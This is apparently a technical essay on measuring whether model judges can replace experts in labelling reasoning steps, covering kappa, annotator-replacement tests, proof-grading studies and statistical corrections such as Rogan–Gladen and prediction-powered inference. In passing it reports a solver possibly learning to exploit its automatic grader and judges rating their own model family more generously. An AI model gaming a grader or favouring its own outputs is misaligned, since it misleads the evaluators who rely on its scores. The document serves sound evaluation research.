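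| The judge agrees with experts as well as a second expert would. | Independent labels from several experts on the same traces, to show how well experts agree with each other |
| The judge is reliable where no expert has checked. | Expert labels on harder problems and newer solvers than the judge's developers used, to show how fast its accuracy falls |

Agreement on average is the easiest kind of agreement to show and the least informative. If a judge wrongly fails ten sound traces and wrongly passes ten flawed ones, its average is exactly right even though 20 of its verdicts are wrong. An average can also hide bias. In a study by Shih and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's scores closely followed those of three annotators. But it scored the one solver from its own model family above the annotators' average on text, audio, video and images, by 0.27 points out of 5 overall. It scored the other two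 solvers 0.15 points below the annotators' average.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Counting agreements one by one avoids that problem but creates another, because most steps are correct. Suppose an expert and a judge both label 1,000 steps:

| | Expert: correct | Expert: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 870 | 80 | 950 |
| Judge: incorrect | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

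They agree on 890 steps, or 89 percent, although the judge missed 80 of the 100 errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two people would reach if each handed out labels at random, at their usual rates:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The judge marks 95 percent of the steps in the table as correct and the expert marks 90 percent, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. Observed agreement is 0.89, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.86) ÷ 0.14, or 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If half of the steps were wrong and the judge flagged half, the same 89 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. A judge that marked every step in the table as correct would agree with the expert 90 percent of the time and have a kappa of 0.

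Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the share of wrong steps even when the judge stays the same. A judge that catches 80 percent of errors and passes 95 percent of correct steps has a kappa of 0.75 if half of the steps are wrong. If only 5 percent are wrong, its raw agreement rises from 87.5 to 94 percent, but its kappa falls to 0.55. A fixed threshold such as "above 0.8 is excellent" therefore makes little sense, and it is more useful to compare the judge's kappa with the kappa between two experts on the same steps.

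Not every chance-corrected measure solves the problem. Zhou and colleagues report a Bennett's S of 0.80 to 0.89 among the step annotators for *MiCEval*, but this measure assumes that every label is equally likely. For the table above, S would be 0.78 instead of 0.21. They had also dropped traces on which the annotators' votes tied, leaving 903 of 1,000. This probably raised agreement further.

### The alternative annotator test

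Kappa doesn't say how good is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It asks whether the judge represents a group of annotators at least as well as a member of the group does, with some allowance for the judge's lower cost. For step labels it works like this:

1. At least three people independently label the same random sample, ideally 50 to 100 items or more. The judge labels it too.
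2. Set one person aside, say C. For each step, work out what share of the other people the judge agrees with, and what share C agrees with.
3. Give the judge a point if its share is at least as high as C's, and give C a point if C's share is at least as high as the judge's. In a tie, both get one.
4. Divide each total by the number of steps. A paired t-test then checks whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than C's rate minus a margin, ε.
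5. Repeat this with each of the other people set aside, and adjust the results for having run several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people. With three people, it has to win against two.

In the circuit problem, suppose experts A and B label "the total resistance is 9 ohms" incorrect, C labels it correct, and the judge labels it incorrect. If we set C aside, the judge agrees with both A and B while C agrees with neither, so only the judge gets a point. If we set A aside instead, the judge and A each agree with B but not with C, so both get a point.

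#### A margin that grows with the expert's price

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.1 when the annotators are crowd workers, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.2 for experts. They reason that experts are more reliable, and so harder to match, and that replacing them saves more.

The choice of margin can change the result. Suppose that on 100 steps the judge does better than C on 5, C does better on 15, and they tie on 80. The judge's rate is 0.85 and C's is 0.95. The gap of 0.10 is well inside the expert margin, and the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.012. If the results against A and B are the same, the judge passes, even though it loses to every expert three times as often as it wins. With the margin for crowd workers, the judge would fail on the same labels.

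This rule is defensible for someone weighing money against accuracy. But it makes the test easiest to pass where experts cost most, so a pass there doesn't show that the judge is as good as an expert. Calderon and colleagues also allow other margins, such as a smaller one where mistakes are more serious, or zero to test whether a model is better than people. Anyone who replaces a physicist with a model judge should report the result at a margin of zero as well as at 0.2.

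Rare errors cause a second problem. If only 10 percent of steps are wrong, a judge that marks every step correct loses to an expert on about 10 steps in 100 and ties on nearly all the rest, so it passes the test with the expert margin. Calderon and colleagues found this weakness in ratings of text summaries, where 89 percent of the items had the top score and a model that always gave the top score would have passed. They correct for it by weighting each item by how rare its majority label is, so that correct and incorrect steps count equally. A judge that never flags an error then fails, so the weighted version should be the default for step labels.

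The t-test also assumes that items are independent, but one misread diagram can cause errors in six consecutive steps. A hundred steps from ten traces therefore provide less evidence than a hundred steps from a hundred traces.

If only one expert is available, the test can still compare the judge with cheaper annotators by measuring which agrees with the expert more often. This shows whether to give the remaining work to the judge or to students. It can't show that the judge equals the expert, and Calderon and colleagues warn that weak annotators would make any judge look good.

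#### A stricter successor

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, changed the procedure so that different people can label different items, as long as each item has at least three human labels. Their test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, swaps one label for the judge's, and compares the agreement of the mixed panel with that of the human panel. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and works for larger groups. The judge passes if, in at least 95 percent of the draws,

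mixed agreement > human agreement − 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

This margin shrinks as people agree more. If three experts have an alpha of 0.80, the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.78. If 10 percent of steps are wrong, replacing one expert with a judge that passes every step would lower alpha to about 0.37. This seems the better of the two tests when experts agree well.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, 35 percent of the 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, and 47 percent passed with at least one of up to five prompting methods. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because each model got several attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on how well people agreed on it. On one text dataset, the human panel had an alpha of 0.90,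 but the mixed panel's alpha was no higher than 0.61 with any model.

One dataset of small photographs has known true labels, so it can be used to check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The test is unreliable when human agreement is low. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. None of their datasets consists of reasoning steps, so their pass rates don't show how well a model would judge steps. Omar and colleagues conclude that researchers should run the test on their own task. Bavaresco (2025) similarly concludes from JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of human judgments, that models need careful validation before they serve as evaluators.

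### Proofs graded by mathematicians

The best evidence that a model judge can match a second expert comes from written proofs without images. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 graders marked 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. The graders had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it. Two of them independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed 90.4 percent of the time.

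GPT-5's grade matched the human grade on 89.3 percent of 292 test proofs, and its majority vote over five runs matched on 90.8 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's majority vote matched on 88.1 percent. GPT-4.1 matched on about 61 percent, less than the 64 percent it would have reached by giving every proof a failing grade.

If two graders independently make mistakes at the same rate p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². Agreement of 90.4 percent implies that each grader is wrong about 5 percent of the time. By the same reasoning, GPT-5 is wrong about 6 percent of the time with one run and 5 percent with five. On this evidence, it is about as accurate as one of these graders.

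With 292 proofs, GPT-5's score could be off by three or four points either way. The assumption that graders err independently is also doubtful, because Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements came from an error that one grader had overlooked. Two people can easily overlook the same subtle error, and that counts as agreement, so the true error rates are probably higher than 5 percent. A single verdict on a whole proof also gives less information than a label on every step, since GPT-5 could reject a proof for the wrong reason and still agree with the expert.

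Giving GPT-5 the official solution made almost no difference (89.0 percent instead of 89.3), which is encouraging for judging problems that have no official solution. But about 84 percent of the problems are at high-school level, so the result may not hold for harder mathematics.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) compares a model's average grades with those of experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded proofs for IMO-style problems using a reference solution and a marking scheme, and experts graded the same proofs from 0 to 7. Across public models, the correlation between its average scores and the experts' was 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones. However, the experts' average scores on the harder set ranged from 3 to 66 percent, and with differences that large, a grader can misgrade many proofs and still rank the models in nearly the right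 order.

On 170 of the company's internal models, the correlation fell to 0.87, so anyone relying on the figure for public models would have expected too much. The internal models may have been closer together in ability, or the grader may have been less accurate on unfamiliar proofs. Luong and colleagues used expert grades for all their main results on proofs and advise combining the automatic grader with human checks. They were much more confident about short final answers, where the same model agreed with people on 791 of 800.

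They also released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions with expert grades, for testing other graders. The solutions fall into four categories of roughly equal size, from correct to incorrect. A judge that always gave the same grade would get only about a quarter right, which removes the problem with raw agreement described above.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) used the same kind of grader on its own proof-writing system. IMO medallists, problem writers and mathematicians graded one full run of the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with Gemini 3 Pro, without seeing the automatic scores. Their scores were highly consistent with the grader's. The paper still treats expert grading as the standard, because the grader can be less accurate on proofs written by AI. It suggests that any gap between the two sets of scores may mean the solver has learned to exploit the grader.

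#### Research-level proofs

Experts agree less as the mathematics gets harder. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, several evaluators independently graded 18 questions. Agreement was at least 80 percent on nine of them, between 60 and 79 percent on eight, and lower on one. The benchmark's regular graders know their own questions better and may do better. But if experts agree only 70 percent of the time, matching a second expert is a weak standard, because a model judge can meet it and still often be wrong.

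*QEDBENCH* (2026) shows how much work a better standard requires for university-level proofs. It used 48 evaluators with doctoral-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science, who graded only problems from the fields they publish in. Two graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Evaluators had to justify each score, mark where the errors were, and give full credit to valid proofs that differed from the reference. The work took more than 1,000 hours, which would cost over $100,000 at the $100 hourly rate used earlier.

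### Judges of images and video

Comparisons that involve images are less like expert work. When Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's step verdicts for *MME-Emotion* against those of five experts, kappa was 0.86, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 93 percent if roughly half of the steps were correct. This agreement is strong, but GPT-4o was given the correct emotion labels. Judging whether GPT-4o is as good as a sixth expert would also require knowing how well the five agree with one another.

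The paper also reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of scores. If the scores were single right-or-wrong labels, that correlation would imply a kappa of at least 0.95, so the higher figure probably comes from averaging over whole answers or over the five experts, which makes a judge look better.

*When Slower Isn't Truer* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested model judges on 812 pairs of responses to questions about misleading images. Two raters had independently chosen the more truthful response in each pair without knowing which models wrote the responses, and senior reviewers had settled disagreements.

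| Judge | Agreement with the human choice | Kappa | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulJudge, trained for the task | 88.4% | 0.79 | 12% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.8% | 0.37 | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.5% | 0.35 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 0.32 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.2% | 0.23 | 48% |

The general models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. Fang and colleagues trained TruthfulJudge, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 7,100 pairs labelled by their own annotation team, so its score shows that a small model can learn a particular team's standard. The raters were trained annotators, and the project paid its annotators $7 to $10 an hour. The raters also compared whole responses, which is easier than labelling steps.

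Calderon and colleagues applied their test to 500 items, each a single feature of a photographed skin lesion, such as its colour or asymmetry. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators, while GPT-4o beat none. The models did well on colour but struggled to judge asymmetry and irregular borders. The annotators were undergraduates, so Gemini's pass is evidence about replacing students, not dermatologists. No judge in these three studies replaces a specialist on problems that only a specialist can mark.

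### The case for replacement

People who favour replacement can fairly object to comparing the judge with an ideal expert, because the real alternative is usually a busy expert with a few minutes per trace, or no check at all. Dekoninck and colleagues' team took four weeks to grade the 5,062 proofs, and the researchers accepted that graders couldn't spend hours studying each problem. Models can write that many new proofs in a day. A judge that is right as often as a grader, and doesn't get worse as it grades more proofs, is then the better choice even without considering cost.

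A model judge can also improve a panel of annotators. In 49 of the 71 cases where a model passed the AltRA test with the default prompt, replacing one person's label with the model's raised the panel's agreement. In subjects such as competition mathematics, strong models now solve problems that most available annotators can't, so human labels can be worse than the model's.

Measuring a judge's agreement with experts can't show that it is better than they are, because every error that the judge finds and the expert misses lowers the judge's score. Having other experts review the disagreements can show which is more accurate. Suppose a judge and an expert disagree on 60 of 1,000 steps, and other experts, who don't know whose label is whose, side with the judge on 40 of them. The expert was then wrong on 40 of those steps and the judge on 20. Any errors that both made add equally to both totals,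 so the judge is still more accurate. Reviewing 60 steps is also much cheaper than having more experts label all 1,000. Supporters of replacement would have a stronger case if they routinely published such results.

### The case against

The main argument against replacing experts is that a model judge's mistakes may fall on the same steps as the solver's, which makes them more harmful. There is some evidence that they do. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge proofs by all four. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 91.6 percent of o3's proofs but only 79.4 percent of its own. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also did worst on their own proofs, but Qwen3-235B did not. An expert with the same overall error rate would be more useful, because the expert is less likely to find the solver's particular mistake convincing. Even a judge from a different model family may miss some of the same errors as the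 solver if their training was similar.

Another objection is that the judge's accuracy only has meaning relative to expert labels. Both statistical tests measure how closely the judge matches a group of people, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that every such test is limited by any bias the people and the model share. If a project stops collecting expert labels altogether, its team can also no longer tell when a new solver or a new version of the judge makes the old validation obsolete.

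The objection most relevant to cost is that there is less evidence for tasks where experts are more expensive. GPT-5's result comes mostly from high-school competition problems. The comparisons with images use emotions, misleading pictures and students' ratings of skin lesions. Expert labels for hard problems with diagrams would cost the most to collect, so few people collect them, and readers can easily mistake the lack of a comparison for evidence that a model judge would do well.

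Both sides have a point, but about different tasks. GPT-5 did about as well as a second human grader at judging whether competition-level proofs were correct, so it is hard to justify paying experts to grade every proof. But none of these studies makes the comparison needed to justify replacing experts in labeling the steps of specialist problems with images, and model judges were weak at catching misread images in the tests described in earlier sections.

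### Dividing the work

A compromise is to let models screen the traces and leave the decision to experts. Dekoninck and colleagues tried a mild version of this. After a few hundred proofs, they began showing graders a summary by o4-mini that pointed out possible gaps but gave no verdict. The graders said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. Because graders might adopt the model's opinions, the researchers checked whether their grades had moved closer to o4-mini's own verdicts, and found no significant change. This suggests there was no large effect, but with a sample of that size they could have missed a shift of two or three points.

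This arrangement saves time on each proof, but an expert still reads all of them. Having experts read only what the judge flags would save more, but nobody would see the errors that the judge passes. On the olympiad-level solutions of *Hard2Verify*, Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than a third of the faulty steps, and even a perfect expert who read only the steps it flagged would miss them too. Screening by flags works well when false alarms are the main problem. When missed errors are the main problem, it works badly unless experts also read a random sample of what the judge passed.

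### When solvers outrun the experts

All of this assumes that an expert can tell whether the trace is right. Dekoninck and colleagues let graders abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. This keeps guesses out of the labels, but it leaves the judge untested on the proofs that graders declined to grade. The more often solvers write such proofs, the less we can infer about the judge from a good score on the rest.

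A judge can rarely rely on the solver's output to indicate that a solution failed. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 produced all but five of those. The final answer, where one exists, is also an unreliable guide to whether the reasoning is valid. When o3 reached the right answer on a set of recent competition problems, its proof was valid only 59.5 percent of the time.

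One response is to find narrower specialists, as *QEDBENCH* did, but their number is limited. Another is to have people check only the judge's explanations of the steps it marks as wrong. Someone who could never have written the proof, or followed all of it, can often confirm that one line divides by zero or that a theorem doesn't apply. This lets the available experts check judgments on a much wider range of proofs, but only when the judge flags an error. If the judge finds no errors in a 40-page argument, the expert has no specific line to check and must either trust the judge or read everything.

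### Computer-checked proof

In mathematics, a program can replace both kinds of judge if the solver writes its argument in a formal language such as Lean. The program checks that every step follows from the ones before it. It needs no reference solution, and fatigue and fluent writing don't affect its result. It can check an argument even if no expert could follow it.

Models used to find formal, computer-checked proofs much harder to write than proofs in ordinary prose. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the best openly available formal system in their comparison solved less than 19 percent of PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct prose proofs for almost 83 percent of the part they tested. Seed-Prover had already reached 50 percent by the time they published, and formal proofs now extend far beyond competition problems, so difficulty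 is becoming a weaker reason to avoid them.

Formal checking can't cover much of what experts mark, because questions such as whether a shadow on a scan suggests a fracture, or whether a proposed reaction is plausible in practice, have no agreed formal version. A formal proof of the result also doesn't show that the solver's original trace was sound. A program that translates the trace into Lean may repair a bad step without reporting it, and the theorem then passes although the original reasoning was wrong.

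With images, the program can check what follows from the premises, but someone still has to supply the premises from the picture. In the triangle problem from the first section, if the formal version correctly states that the angle at C is a right angle, the program will reject the claim that triangle ADC is equilateral, which is the error that checking the answer misses. But in the circuit problem, a solver that misreads the resistors as being in series will enter that as a premise. It can then give a valid formal proof that the battery delivers 960 joules in a minute, when the right answer is 4,320.

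Even so, formal checking lets the expert compare a short list of premises with the problem and its diagram instead of following a long argument. For the circuit, the expert only has to look at how the wires run.

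## How to combine model judgments with a small expert sample

A model can judge every trace while experts label a small random sample. Comparing their labels with the model's on that sample shows how far off the model's totals are, which makes it possible to correct figures such as a solver's error rate. It doesn't correct the labels on individual steps, so anyone who relies on those still needs an accurate judge.

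### Drawing the gold set

1. List all the traces, grouped by solver and by the difficulty of the problem.
2. Pick traces at random within each group, and record what share of the group they make up.
3. Have experts label these traces without seeing the judge's verdicts, following the same rules as the judge.
4. Run the judge on the same traces, with the same model version, prompt and settings as on all the others.
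5. Calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each solver.
6. Use them to correct the judge's totals.
7. If the judge changes, run the new one on the same gold set. If the solver changes, have experts label some of the new solver's traces.

Grouping by difficulty matters because a judge's accuracy varies with it. Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of wrong steps on easy problems and 40 percent on hard ones. A gold set with equal numbers of wrong steps from each group would put the judge's sensitivity at 60 percent, which is too high for a collection of mostly hard problems. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a version of its correction that lets the judge's error rates differ between groups.

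The number of wrong steps in the gold set limits how precisely it can measure sensitivity. With 100 independent wrong steps, a measured sensitivity of 0.6 has a margin of error of about 10 points. Finding 100 wrong steps takes about 330 labels if 30 percent of steps are wrong, but 2,000 if only 5 percent are.

Anyone tuning the judge's prompt should use labelled traces outside the gold set. A prompt tuned on the gold set will perform better there than on other traces, so the correction will be too small.

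### Correcting the share of flagged steps

A judge flags some wrong steps and, by mistake, some correct ones:

flagged share = error rate × sensitivity + (1 − error rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the error rate gives:

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + error rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for the error rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

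true error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge flags 25 percent of steps and has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9, the true error rate is (0.25 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.5, or 30 percent. With 1,000 steps, of which 300 are wrong, the judge would flag 180 of the wrong steps and 70 of the 700 correct ones. That is 250 steps in total, which matches the 25 percent flagged.

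Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to model judges and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates. They count a correct response as the positive result, which swaps the meanings of sensitivity and specificity. In their simulations, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time, as intended, while intervals around the raw score almost never did.

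The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags correct and wrong steps equally often. The smaller J is, the more the correction magnifies mistakes in the gold set. In the example above, J is 0.5, and measuring specificity one point too high raises the estimated error rate by about 1.4 points. With a J of 0.1, the same measurement error would raise it by about 6.4 points. The formula can also give a negative error rate, as it would if the judge in the example flagged only 8 percent of a solver's steps. The usual practice is then to report zero.

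The correction can also make the estimate less precise than the expert labels alone. With 500 independent labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge in the example, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of 6.4 points. Without the judge, the share of the 500 steps that experts marked wrong has a margin of 4.0 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than the labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85 percent when half of the items are wrong, and above about 93 percent when a tenth are.

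None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

### How an uncorrected judge reverses a ranking

As explained earlier, a judge can put solvers in the wrong order if it catches one solver's errors more easily than another's. In this example, specificity is 0.9 for both solvers:

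| Solver | Wrong steps | Sensitivity | Flagged steps | Corrected with the solver's own sensitivity | Corrected with the average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.7 | 22% | 20% | 24% |
| B | 25% | 0.5 | 20% | 25% | 20% |

Solver B makes more mistakes but looks better, because the judge misses half of them. The judge might miss them because they are fluent misreadings of the image, or because B comes from the judge's own model family, like the solver that Gemini 3 Pro scored generously in the study by Shih and colleagues.

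With one average sensitivity for both solvers, the same formula applies to both flagged shares, so the correction can't change their order. It also doubles B's false lead from two points to four, because it divides by a J of 0.5. Correcting the ranking requires expert labels for each solver.

Fiedler (2026) found a severe case of this with real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Mistral Large judged the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95 percent interval entirely below zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

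Measuring the error rates separately removed the confident mistake, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to be useful. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each solver and the difference between them. A large difference is a clear warning that a shared correction may mislead, but a small difference does not guarantee that the correction is accurate. On mathematics questions, the data were consistent with an equal J for both models, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were almost level.

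A weak judge can reverse a ranking completely. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for questions with two possible answers, when the judge marks solvers by comparing their answers with its own. Suppose every solver correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks each extra correct answer as a mistake because it differs from its own, so the best solver gets the lowest score. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B judged ten leading models on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. It answered 79 percent of the questions correctly itself, but its ranking of the models was far from correct.

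### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses expert labels only to measure the judge. Prediction-powered inference starts from the experts' own estimate and uses the judge to improve it:

estimate = experts' error rate in the gold set + λ × (judge's flagged share overall − judge's flagged share in the gold set)

Suppose experts find that 28 percent of the steps in the gold set are wrong, and the judge flags 23 percent of the steps in the gold set but 25 percent of all steps. The gold set probably has a slightly lower error rate than the full collection by chance, so the estimate should go up. With a weight λ of 1, it rises by the full difference of two percentage points, to 30 percent.

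A weight of 1 gives a poor judge too much influence. *PPI++* (2023) introduced the adjustable weight, which in large samples makes the estimate at least as precise as one from expert labels alone. With many judge verdicts, the best weight is the covariance between the expert's and the judge's labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels, so a judge that flags steps at random gets a weight of about zero. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9, the best weight is 0.56, and the estimate becomes 29.1 percent.

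With the best weight and many judge verdicts, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times the variance from expert labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. If ρ is 0.6, the variance falls to 64 percent, so 500 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts give the same precision as about 780 expert labels alone (500 ÷ 0.64). Matching the precision of 500 expert labels alone would take 320 combined with the judge's verdicts.

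The correlation follows from figures that a careful validation already reports:

ρ = J × √[error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ (flagged share × (1 − flagged share))]

For the judge in the running example, ρ is 0.53, and 500 expert labels combined with its judgments give an estimate about as precise as 690 expert labels alone. The three invented judges used earlier to explain macro F1 have correlations between 0.31 and 0.38, so they would save only 9 to 14 percent of the expert labels. All three scored about 65 on VisualProcessBench's mix of steps. The best general model in the published results for that benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only slightly higher, at 67.1.

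The saving can be much larger for text than for image-based step labels, where there is less evidence that a model can replace human annotators. About 64 percent of the competition proofs that Dekoninck and colleagues collected were wrong, and GPT-5 agreed with human graders on 89.3 percent of the full set. If GPT-5 accepts wrong proofs as often as it rejects correct ones, its correlation with the graders is about 0.77, and combining its judgments with 500 expert labels gives an estimate about as precise as 1,250 expert labels alone would.

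#### Choosing between the two corrections

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, even with λ fixed at 1. They also show that with the best λ, no method is more precise for yes-or-no labels drawn at random. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice whenever the gold set comes from the solver under evaluation.

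The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the gold set comes from a different source than the steps being evaluated. Suppose the gold set comes from an old solver that gets 30 percent of its steps wrong, and a new solver gets only 10 percent wrong. If the judge keeps its sensitivity of 0.6 and specificity of 0.9, it flags 15 percent of the new solver's steps. The correction gives (0.15 − 0.1) ÷ 0.5, or 10 percent, which is right. Prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1 adds the five-point gap between the experts' and the judge's error rates on the old solver, and gives 20 percent.

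Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason. But the correction depends on the judge catching both solvers' errors equally well, and a better solver's remaining errors are probably harder to catch. Checking this requires expert labels on the new solver's traces, and anyone with enough of them can use prediction-powered inference instead.

### The limit on savings

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can at most halve the number of expert labels if it is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The proof rests on several assumptions:

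- Experts and the judge both give yes-or-no verdicts.
- Experts label a random sample, and the method of estimation is unbiased.
- The method uses only the verdicts, and nothing about the individual problems.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

For step labels, the last condition compares the judge's rate of agreement with the expert to the share of steps the solver gets right. Suppose 10 percent of a solver's steps are wrong and the judge also mislabels 10 percent. At best, the judge catches every wrong step and flags an equal number of correct ones. Half of its flags are then false, ρ² is 0.44, and combining the judge's labels with 500 expert labels gives an estimate as precise as 900 expert labels alone would. If the judge's mistakes are evenly split between misses and false alarms, the estimate is only as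 precise as one from about 620 expert labels.

The limit matters more as solvers improve. Suppose a strong judge catches 90 percent of wrong steps and passes 95 percent of correct ones. If 30 percent of a solver's steps are wrong, the judge makes 500 expert labels worth about 1,760. If only 5 percent are wrong, 500 labels are worth about 850, and the judge agrees with experts on 94.75 percent of steps, just below the solver's own accuracy of 95 percent. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but when wrong steps are this rare, about half of its flags are false.

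A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of a large saving. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can have any agreement rate from 50 percent to just below 100 and still save nothing. They also measured the possible savings on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' responses. With yes-or-no verdicts, the judge never more than doubled the value of the expert labels, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, the gain was often much smaller.

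If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the solver, the limit on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Such a judge may be possible because checking a step can be easier than writing it, and a trained judge may be better at checking than any solver is at solving. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict also increased the savings on MMLU, but they stayed below a factor of two when the judge and solver were about equally strong.

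The same limit applies to cheap human labels. If students mark the traces and a professor marks a sample, adding the students' labels can at most double the value of the professor's labels, unless the students judge steps more accurately than the solver writes them.

Combining several imperfect judges is a way to do without any expert labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) estimates the judges' error rates from the pattern of their agreements. The method assumes that the judges err independently once it has accounted for factors such as item difficulty. Models that misread a diagram in the same way would break this assumption, and their shared mistake would look like a reliable verdict. The paper recommends expert labels instead when it is feasible to collect them and independence is doubtful.

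### Steps from one trace are not independent

The calculations so far treat each step label as independent evidence. In the circuit problem, however, the solver's misreading of the diagram also made the total resistance and the current wrong. An expert who has seen one of these errors learns little from the others about how often the solver goes wrong.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to Kish:

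design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of steps per trace, and r is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the steps within a trace are. VisualProcessBench has 9.4 steps per trace. If r is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 8.4 × 0.2, or about 2.7, so 1,000 step labels give about as much information as 370 independent ones. The margin of error is about 1.6 times as wide as it would be if the steps were independent. If r were 1, each trace would count as a single observation however many steps it had.

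Ignoring similarities between items from the same source makes prediction-powered inference look far more precise than it is. In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, Broska and Howes (2026) tested the method on television news, where a face recognition system identified politicians and images from the same broadcast tended to be alike. Standard 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value less than 60 percent of the time. Their corrected version can reach 95 percent, and it also works when experts have labelled only some of the steps in a trace.

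For simple averages, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the data to estimate the dependence between items in the same group. This requires enough groups, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as a common minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items, including when the items come in groups. If several solvers attempt the same problems, all traces of a problem should form one group, because one confusing diagram can mislead every solver.

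The dependence also affects how many steps an expert should mark in each trace. Suppose an expert needs five minutes to understand a problem and another five to mark all 9.4 steps of an average trace. In an hour, the expert can mark six whole traces, or three random steps in each of about nine traces. With r at 0.2, the whole traces are worth 21 independent steps and the partial ones 19.5, so marking whole traces is slightly better. With r at 0.5, the figures are 11 and 14, so marking a few steps in more traces is better. The advantage of partial marking is probably smaller in practice, because an expert can seldom judge step 7 without reading the first six.

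### Sending disputed traces to experts

Experts are most useful for correcting individual labels where the judge is likely to be wrong. A project might send them traces where two judges disagree, where repeated runs of one judge give different verdicts, or where the judge chose "cannot tell".

Traces on which judges disagree are a poor basis for estimating the overall error rate. Suppose two judges disagree on 200 of 1,000 traces, and experts find an error in half of those 200. If 10 percent of the other 800 also contain an error, the true rate is 18 percent, but an estimate from the disputed traces alone would be 50 percent.

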